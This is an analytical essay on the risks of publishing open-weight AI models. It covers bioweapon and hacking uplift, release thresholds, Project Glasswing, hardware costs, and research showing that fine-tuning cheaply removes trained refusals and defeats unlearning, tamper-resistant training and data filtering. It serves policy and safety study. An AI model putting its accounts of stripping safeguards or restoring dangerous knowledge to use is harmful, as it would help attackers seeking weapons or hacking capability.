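Amodei worries most about biology because AI could change who is able to kill on a large scale. An attacker needs both the wish to kill and rare skill, and few people have both. Someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a career and a lot to lose. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had skilled members and killed 14 people with nerve gas in 1995, never used a contagious agent. Amodei fears that a capable model could supply the missing skill by guiding an unskilled person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer repair a computer.

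In mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and the company introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4. How much this increase matters depends on the chance of success without a model, which may be tiny for a novice.

Amodei worries less about hacking than about biological attacks, partly because hacking is much less likely to kill people and partly because defenders have a better chance of keeping up. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to its users. Health workers facing a new disease have to detect the outbreak, then vaccinate and treat huge numbers of people while it spreads on its own. Amodei calls this a multi-year task at best, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up the rollout of Covid vaccines.

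Companies that make DNA to order could also stop an attacker by screening what customers buy, and Amodei supports requiring them to do so. But he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He regards screening as a supplement to safeguards on models, not a replacement.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few people may want to carry out a biological attack even if they can. Such an attack could infect the attacker, takes months of patience and is hard to aim at particular people. He thinks this is flimsy protection, because the motive "only has to materialize once".

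The blogger Scott Alexander is less alarmed. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he notes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism incidents is zero. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and expects governments to react after the first deaths. But he admits that attacks are so rare that none may happen between those two stages. For his argument to hold, a smaller attack would also have to come before anyone publishes a model capable of the worst ones, since a later ban would not remove the copies. If models improve quickly, governments would have little time to act.

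### Delay or a permanent limit

In the mild form of this view, a developer holds back only until defenders are ready. Brockman's post of 17 August 2026 is an example. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun giving its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. Brockman warned, with a link to GLM-5.3, that the next open-weight model, due at the end of August, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He advised organisations to find and fix their flaws at once, while defenders still had an advantage. OpenAI does not expect that advantage to last, and predicts in its cybersecurity action plan that AI with advanced hacking abilities will almost certainly become available worldwide.

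In the strong form, a developer never publishes weights above the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, titled a section of *AI #179 Part 2* "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Fears about biology lead to this form more naturally than fears about software. Software owners can eventually repair the flaws a particular model can find, but defences against a pandemic may take many years, and a developer that waits for them may never publish.

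CFG's report is close to the strong form. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that a model which developers cannot release safely "must not be released at all". They propose four levels of access:

- Developers publish the weights of most models, as they do now.
- For models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers can download the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet users like this.
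- Other researchers work with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never receive the weights.
- Developers withhold models that are too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. A model's level could change if better ways to trace copies made some releases safer. The weakest part of the proposal is the download for researchers, since LLaMA leaked under a similar arrangement. The sandbox avoids that problem but rules out research that needs full control of the model.

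### Project Glasswing

If weights stay private, defenders need another way to use the model. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to provide this for cybersecurity. About 50 organisations that maintain important software got vetted access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own code.

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with the help of an earlier model.

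Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and agreed with its severity rating for 1,094, or 62%. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

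The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing has been patched and that Anthropic asks people to trust it without giving details. The 14% was an early figure, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic has a good reason not to describe unpatched flaws. But outsiders still cannot check most of the results.

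The slow repairs also matter for the mild form of the argument, because a delay helps defenders only as much as they can repair before it ends. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to their fixing their own code, while open-source projects depend on volunteers. Many projects therefore need more people to make repairs rather than a stronger model.

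Glasswing left out most of those who might have benefited. The Next Web reports that no European government had access at first and that the White House spent weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations. A US Federal Reserve official quoted by GARP, a risk managers' association, said banks of all sizes were concerned about getting access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including hospitals and water suppliers, in more than 15 countries. The project had reached about 200 organisations, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

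### Who sets the threshold

Developers currently set their own thresholds. Özcan and colleagues give the example that in 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that such benchmarks do not measure help with weapons. R1 may therefore have been safer than Opus 4, but nobody could tell without a shared test.

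Amodei does not want companies to make this decision alone. In *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, Rogelberg (2026) reports Amodei's view that a few AI leaders, himself included, should not control the technology's future. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes that independent testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, but only because of these risks and with protections against political favouritism. He would also let the government reverse a release, which would work only for a hosted model.

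A public body would still need an agreed measure of danger. Özcan and colleagues compare two expert reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without expert help, but RAND was much more worried about general-purpose language models, which the Academies had barely examined.

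### When others reach it

A threshold also loses much of its value if another developer publishes an equally capable model. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) argues that Amodei's defences all assume attackers cannot get the weights, and that the only defence proposed for when they can is something like worldwide surveillance, which Amodei himself warns against.

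Amodei responds that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks a narrow agreement on biological weapons is possible because even dictatorships do not want bioterrorism. He offers more hope than plan for such cooperation, and the strong form depends on it because one developer that refuses to take part can publish what the others withhold. Under the mild form, a temporary lead is still useful if defenders use it to repair software.

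### Whether withholding concentrates power

Alexander writes that open weights could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and living as "corporate serfs". Özcan and colleagues accept that their proposal could leave most of the world without access to some models, and consider this a natural consequence of managing the risk. Amodei's answer is outside oversight, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. He reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that they had begun work by November.

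Evaluators can expose a company that breaks its promises, but the company still has a model that others lack, and its government has power over the company and the model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Mythos 5 and a related model. According to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, Anthropic switched both models off worldwide within hours, and every Glasswing partner lost access to Mythos 5. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had been using it for eleven days.

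## Who can run and modify a model once its weights are public

Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 because it had kept the weights private, but nobody can switch off a model whose weights are public. People who download the model still need a machine that can run it. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter describing open-weight models as ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". This is accurate for downloading a model and nearly accurate for running a small one. To run one of the largest models at full speed, a user has to buy a server that costs as much as a house, or rent one. Modifying a model usually takes more memory and skill than running it.

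### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all the weights in fast memory. The amount is easy to work out:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A billion parameters at one byte each take up one gigabyte. Developers often train a model at two bytes per parameter and publish a second copy at one byte. Anyone can then round each weight further, a process called quantization, to one of 16 values, which takes half a byte.

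The table applies the formula to two models from 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is one of the larger open-weight models. Meta's Muse Glimmer came out on 10 August under a permissive licence, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for use on a person's own machine.

| | GLM-5.2 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 744 billion | 29.6 billion |
| Memory at two bytes each | 1,488 GB | 59 GB |
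| Memory at one byte each | 744 GB | 30 GB |
| Memory at half a byte each | 372 GB | 15 GB |
| Suitable hardware | A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips (at one byte) | One high-end gaming card (at half a byte) |
| Price to buy | $320,000 to $420,000 | Under $2,500 for the card |
| Price to rent | About $37 an hour | About $0.72 an hour |

GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for any one token. This makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different parameters, so the computer has to keep them all loaded.

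Actual files are often somewhat larger than the formula predicts, because engineers leave the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF* has a main file of 16.8 GB, plus an optional 1.4 GB for reading images. NVIDIA's half-byte copy of GLM-5.2 takes up about 465 GB, according to vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models. The cloud company Phala got closer to the formula, cutting the weights from 755 GB to 368 GB, according to its *Running GLM-5.2 1M Context on a Single 8×H200 Node* (2026).

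A user also needs spare memory for the text the model is processing. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, which leaves 384 GB after loading GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter. For the longest inputs, about a million tokens, vLLM recommends eight newer B200 chips with 180 GB each.

Published parameter counts for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, differ. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives 753 billion, Unsloth's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 744 billion and vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.3* gives about 743 billion. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, for which its table in *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* gives 744 billion. The counts probably differ because only some include an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead to save time. In a user's log on the discussion page of Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, the program skips such a layer, and the file sizes in the log imply that the layer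 has about 10 billion parameters. The difference doesn't affect the choice of hardware, since the model fits on the same server with or without the layer.

### What the hardware costs

NVIDIA doesn't publish list prices for its data-centre chips. *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives a range of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s. This is only a rough guide because it comes from other companies' estimates.

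Rental prices are easier to check. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median of $4.61 an hour for one H200 in November 2026. At that price, eight cost $36.88 an hour, or about $885 a day. A user could rent eight continuously for nearly 14 months before spending $370,000, the typical price of the server. The owner of a server also pays for electricity. Prices for the same chip ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, so a customer who compares prices may pay less than half the median.

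A hobbyist can run Muse Glimmer on a gaming card or a laptop. On an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, Meta measured about 75 tokens a second. Adding a small "drafter" model, which proposes 16 tokens at a time for the main model to check, raised the speed to 233. On an Apple laptop chip, the M4 Max, the model ran at 24 tokens a second without the drafter and 38 with it.

### Three ways round the hardware barrier

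People who can't buy the hardware can rent a machine, pay a company that already runs the model, or use a smaller or more compressed model. These options differ in how much oversight they allow.

Someone who rents a machine controls everything that runs on it. They can load an altered copy of the model and leave out any filters. The cloud company has their payment details and can close their account, but it generally doesn't monitor what customers do on the machines they rent. It would probably hear about misuse from a victim or the police. A customer turned away by one company can try another, and Sarı's price index covers 75 providers. But chips can be scarce. In November, only 30% of the index's H100 listings had confirmed stock, though some of the others may have had chips too.

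Hosts sell access by the token, and the customer doesn't need hardware to run the model. Featherless' *meta-models/Muse-Glimmer-30B* (2026) lists prices of $0.30 for input and $1.10 for output, presumably per million tokens, the usual unit. This route allows the most oversight because all requests pass through the host's servers, so the host can filter them, keep logs and ban abusers, much as the developer of a closed model can.

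However, the original developer has no part in this. NVIDIA, for instance, offers a trial of GLM-5.2 under its own terms of service and says it neither owns nor developed the model. If several hosts offer the same weights, a customer can choose the one with the loosest rules. Some hosts also promise not to keep customers' data. *How far behind are open models?* notes that organisations testing AI models use such hosts to keep their test questions private. This use is legitimate, but a criminal could use the same service, and investigators would find no logs.

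People can run a compressed or smaller model on their own computers with almost no oversight, because they don't need an account or, after the download, an internet connection.

### What compression costs in quality

Most models lose very little performance when stored at half a byte per parameter. Meta measured an average loss of 1.0% across 15 benchmarks for its 16.8 GB version of Muse Glimmer, and 0.2% for a version 3 GB larger.

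Fitting GLM-5.2 on a desktop computer takes much heavier compression. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, publishes a "1-bit" copy of roughly 210 GB, which is 86% smaller than the original with its two bytes per weight. A true 1-bit copy would be 93 GB, but Unsloth keeps many weights at higher precision. The 1-bit copy's most likely next token matches the original's about 76% of the time, compared with 82% for the 2-bit copy.

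A match rate of 76% can overstate the model's loss of ability, because a different word is often just as good. But small errors can build up over a long task. Unsloth's case that the 1-bit copy performs well rests on one prompt given to three models, which is a demonstration rather than a test. Match rates also don't measure how well the compressed copy does at dangerous tasks, which is what a developer worried about misuse would want to know.

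Speed is another limit. Unsloth ran the 1-bit copy on an Apple desktop with 256 GB of memory at about 21.6 tokens a second. SlavikF, in *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, reports only 4 tokens a second for a 3-bit copy on a gaming card, with most of the model in ordinary, slower memory. At that speed, an agent would take nearly three days to write a million tokens. The Apple machine would take 13 hours, and a server running at 70 tokens a second would take four. A patient user can wait that long for a single task, but someone attacking many targets at once probably can't.

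Smaller models may matter more than heavier compression. According to Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the Z.ai model of that name outperforms GLM-5.2 with less than half as many parameters (320 billion), and its 1-bit version runs in 102 GB of memory.

### Running and modifying

Running a model takes enough memory to hold the weights and the text, but training it takes far more. For each parameter, the most common training method stores the weight and the direction in which to adjust it, at two bytes each, plus about 12 bytes of records that keep the adjustments accurate. That comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or about 11,900 GB for GLM-5.2, which would fit on eleven servers with eight H200s each for about $9,700 a day. Muse Glimmer would need about 474 GB, which fits on four H200s for around $440 a day. These are minimums, since training also stores intermediate results in memory.

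There is a much cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each large matrix W that they want to change:

W′ = W + B × A

Muse Glimmer's layers are 6,656 numbers wide, and a square matrix of that width has about 44.3 million weights. If LoRA's matrices B and A are 16 numbers across on their narrow side, they have about 213,000 weights between them, or 0.5% as many. Only those weights require the extra memory used in training. A skilled person can therefore adapt a model on roughly the hardware that runs it, though LoRA is less suited to teaching a model a large amount of new material.

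The software for modifying large models is also public. Z.ai names two free programs for training GLM-5.2 further, one of which its own team uses for reinforcement learning. Users still need good training examples and the skill to tell whether the result is better.

### Four kinds of actor

In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues sort the people who might use a frontier model into four tiers:

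- Ordinary users leave the weights unchanged. They run the model with existing software and try published tricks for getting round its refusals.
- Skilled developers use a single server and public tools such as LoRA.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model, build agents around it and optimise the full system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to those of the company that made the model.

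Tse and colleagues think that how the tiers interact "matters more than any tier in isolation". Only a few people could turn a large model to harmful ends on their own, but a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The team has to do this work only once, because the altered model can be copied with almost no effort.

People can already use a compressed model without knowing how to compress one. In one month, they downloaded Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, a compressed version of a 744-billion-parameter model, 480,497 times. Few of them would have known how to compress the model well themselves.

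Someone who downloads an already modified model doesn't need the skill to modify it, but still needs the hardware to run it. A modified GLM-5.2 requires a server or a very large desktop computer, while a modified Muse Glimmer runs on a gaming card. The interaction between tiers is most worrying for small models, or when a host agrees to serve an altered large one. Tse and colleagues accept that computing costs still concentrate the risk from the largest models among well-resourced actors. But at $37 an hour, many criminal groups could afford to run a model the size of GLM-5.2.

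Developers should therefore test what the most capable tier of users could get a model to do, even if they expect most users to be in the lowest tier. Z.ai's gains in hacking from further training alone suggest how large the difference between tiers can be.

### Whether compute and tools hold people back

In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026, Lambert argues that publishing the weights of a model like Mythos would not give everyone its abilities. The best attackers would get better tools, he writes, but "it won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He says a user would need the weights, a "harness" (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) and the computing power to run the model. Far fewer people have all three than can download the weights.

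Lambert's estimate of $10,000 a day assumes a model with about 8 trillion parameters running on around 100 H100 chips. He warns readers not to treat this as a reference figure, but the arithmetic works. At one byte each, the weights would take up 8,000 GB, which is the memory capacity of 100 H100s. At Sarı's median of $3.92 per chip per hour, the chips would cost about $9,400 a day in November 2026. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would roughly halve the cost.

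The harness is probably a weaker barrier than Lambert suggests. He calls Anthropic's Claude Code the best-known example, and Z.ai used it to run GLM-5.3 on its hacking tests. People can evidently run an open model in a closed company's harness, and free harnesses exist too. Anthropic may still have better, unreleased tools for Mythos.

On compute, critics can reply that costs are falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study by MIT researchers, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that applied to Lambert's $10,000 a day, the same ability would cost $1,000 to $2,000 a day after one year and $100 to $400 after two.

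But the fall comes partly from better models and software, and chips haven't become steadily cheaper to rent. Sarı's median hourly price for the newest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because the mix of chips on offer changed. An 8-trillion-parameter model would therefore stay expensive to run for some time after its release. People would get its abilities cheaply only once someone made a smaller model that matched it. Publishing the large model would make that easier, since developers could distil it without the limits a closed developer puts on access.

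Lambert also says little about hosts. If a company ran a published Mythos-sized model and spread the cost over thousands of customers, each would pay only for the tokens they used. The expense would then keep most people from running the model privately but not from using it. Whether the expense limited misuse would depend on how carefully hosts monitored their customers, and I know of no survey of this.

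### How long frontier ability takes to reach a home computer

The research organisation Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card could run open models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on a combined index of ability in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 when it came out in December 2024.

These data end in August 2025, but a more recent comparison fits the same range. In the results Meta published with Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Google's Gemma4-31B scored 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, scored 85% in Epoch's data. This comparison is weak evidence because it relies on one test that models have nearly mastered, and different organisations may have run it differently.

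Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the delay in everyday use may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of models that fit on a gaming card, the delay is closer to one or two years. Large open models arrive sooner, about four months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index, but hardly anyone can run them at home.

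### Downloads and derivatives

Hugging Face's collection page for *GLM-5.2* shows 2.73 million downloads of the main version and 1.69 million of the one-byte version. Muse Glimmer had 521,000, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer* page. These counts are a poor guide to the number of users because an automated system may download the same files many times, and a host may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. It is unlikely that millions of people have a machine that can run GLM-5.2.

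Counts of derivatives give a better idea of what people do with the weights. Soon after its release, GLM-5.3 had 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones. The Llama and Qwen families each had well over 100,000 derivatives by August 2025, but people had had more time to modify them, and both families include many small models that are cheap to train. The early figures for GLM-5.3 are consistent with many people being able to compress a very large model and few being able to retrain it. However, counts of public derivatives leave out private work such as that of Cursor, which retrained Kimi K2.5 at great expense and sold the result without publishing the weights.

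## Whether safeguards last once the weights are public

Anyone able to retrain a model can try to change how it responds to dangerous requests. Whether they succeed depends on the kind of safeguard. Some safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring and account bans. Others are in the weights themselves, such as trained refusal of dangerous requests or a lack of knowledge about a dangerous subject.

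Once a model's weights are published, the safeguards around it last only if the user chooses to keep them. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls such tools "trivial" for users to disable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends them, because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give companies something to build into their products. Publication can also weaken safeguards on other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one.

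### Trained refusals

Further training can usually remove a model's refusals. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. It counted only tampered versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is little use to a criminal. Without this condition, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%. Even with the condition, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Size did not protect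 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which reached 0.88 and 0.93 in a smaller trial.

Companies can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though much less than deliberate tampering did. The average score for one version of Llama 3 was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues note that even common, harmless datasets can have this effect. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents should repeat the safety tests afterwards rather than rely on the original developer's results.

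### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. In unlearning, they train a finished model to lose a particular kind of knowledge. In tamper-resistant training, they prepare the model to withstand hostile changes, often by simulating attacks during training. They usually measure how well a safeguard lasts by the number of hostile fine-tuning steps it withstands. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.

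Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands of training steps or more. *Open Technical Problems* reports that when other teams attack the same kinds of model, the best withstand only several hundred. The UK AI Security Institute is more pessimistic, and says that dozens of training examples can undo current methods within minutes.

One reason for the difference is that inventors may test their defences against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against an attack limited to 64 steps, with 2% harmful examples. Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against that attack, but the score was at least 0.82 against a full-strength one. The researchers rebuilt seven defences, and none withstood the full set of attacks. A published model protected by another well-known method, TAR, did somewhat better, with a worst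 harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's. But even before anyone had tampered with it, the TAR model scored about 18% on a general test, compared with 45% for the original.

The usual explanation is that these methods leave most of the knowledge in place and only change whether the model uses it, so a little more training brings the knowledge back. If that is right, a developer would do better to assume that the safeguards will fail and measure how dangerous the model is without them, or to try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material.

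### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took the first option before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. As of March 2026, *Open Technical Problems* had identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker who has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI's researchers applied the company's best reinforcement learning methods to the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters.

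The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Afterwards it refused almost none, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. They then made one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They trained the biology version on specialist questions and taught it to make better use of a web browser. They trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text.

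In biology, the researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, OpenAI's closed model, whose refusals they had also removed. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on three others. Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3 on the first test, so the two are probably about equal on it. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The modified model was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

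The version of gpt-oss trained for hacking scored below o3 on every test. The training improved its results on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 carried out a whole attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

OpenAI rates a model's biology ability "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach High in either biology or hacking. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. It published the weights of the original gpt-oss models but not those of the modified versions.

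Testing a modified version of a model is much more informative than counting the released version's refusals. On one set of questions about the stages of a biological attack, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the modified version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. A developer that had tested only the released version would have learned nothing about the model's ability to answer them.

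The test still can't show the most an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that they did not restore the dangerous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which makes OpenAI's conclusion less reassuring. They also did not modify the rival open models, so the tests probably exaggerate gpt-oss's lead over them, which suggests that the release added even less risk than the scores imply. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks, so the scores don't directly measure the chance of an attack.

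The results are also out of date. A comparison with o3 is weak evidence about much stronger models such as OpenAI's Astra. Further training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but it greatly improved Z.ai's GLM-5.3. OpenAI's weak result may therefore have been due to the limits of gpt-oss or of the particular training, and a developer can't assume that further training would improve its own model as little. The researchers warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

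### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers can instead remove dangerous text before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI did this to a limited extent with gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut, after training both models to stop refusing. They found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest.

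O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more strictly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by excluding every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep harmless documents that contained those terms. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

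The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing subject with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the protections applied after pretraining.

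A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's processing of a chosen subject, could prevent this. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with such passages, every defence failed. They also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit and often increased the models' scores on the dangerous material.

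The computation needed to attack a filtered model is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full fine-tuning run from *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. The run used 305 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is little computation, and suggest that suitable data could be the greater obstacle. The collection of texts they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to create, and a dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. But a cruder collection might be enough for an attack, and nobody knows how crude it could be. Once one group had made a collection, it could also share it with others.

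### How well the result holds up

Later studies confirm that filtering works selectively but disagree about how long the effect lasts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They tested removing whole documents and removing individual tokens, which keeps more of the useful text around a medical phrase. With token removal, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document removal, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Neither method noticeably harmed unrelated abilities, though removing tokens made the model slightly worse at biology.

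The factor of 7,000 measures how much the model failed to learn, and teaching it the subject later is far easier than you might expect from that number. Restoring the lost ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering, the kind O'Brien and colleagues used.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got an even weaker result for document filtering. They measured how much medical text a one-billion-parameter model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens, fewer than the 0.15 million needed after unlearning. They also tried a third method, adjusting the model at regular intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting medical text. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much as with filtering alone, with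 little effect on performance on general text.

The figure for filtering in *DETER* is about 3,000 times smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model's predictions of medical text had recovered. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer difficult questions, which may take much more training. The tenfold advantage over other methods may therefore depend on the test, the subject and the model. The better result in *DETER*, 2.09 million tokens, is also modest. By the usual rule of six calculations per parameter per token, training the model on that many tokens would take an H100 chip less than a minute.

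Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that work with proteins. These models are useful in medicine but could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. On one test, which measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, increasing model size helped the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the effect came from a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but it started very low.

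Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good uses for it, such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes how a developer could avoid this by confining each sensitive subject to its own removable part of the model during a single training run. The developer could then publish the weights without those parts and offer the complete model to vetted researchers through a hosted service. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a part withstood malicious fine-tuning better than unlearning did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a related method separated biology from other knowledge more cleanly than earlier versions of the idea.

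### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents, such as how a particular virus behaves in the laboratory. A model that has never read these details can't easily work them out from novels or computer code. Filtering seems much less effective against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, because a model can pick these up almost anywhere. In some earlier experiments, models trained without toxic material were easier to trick into harmful behaviour.

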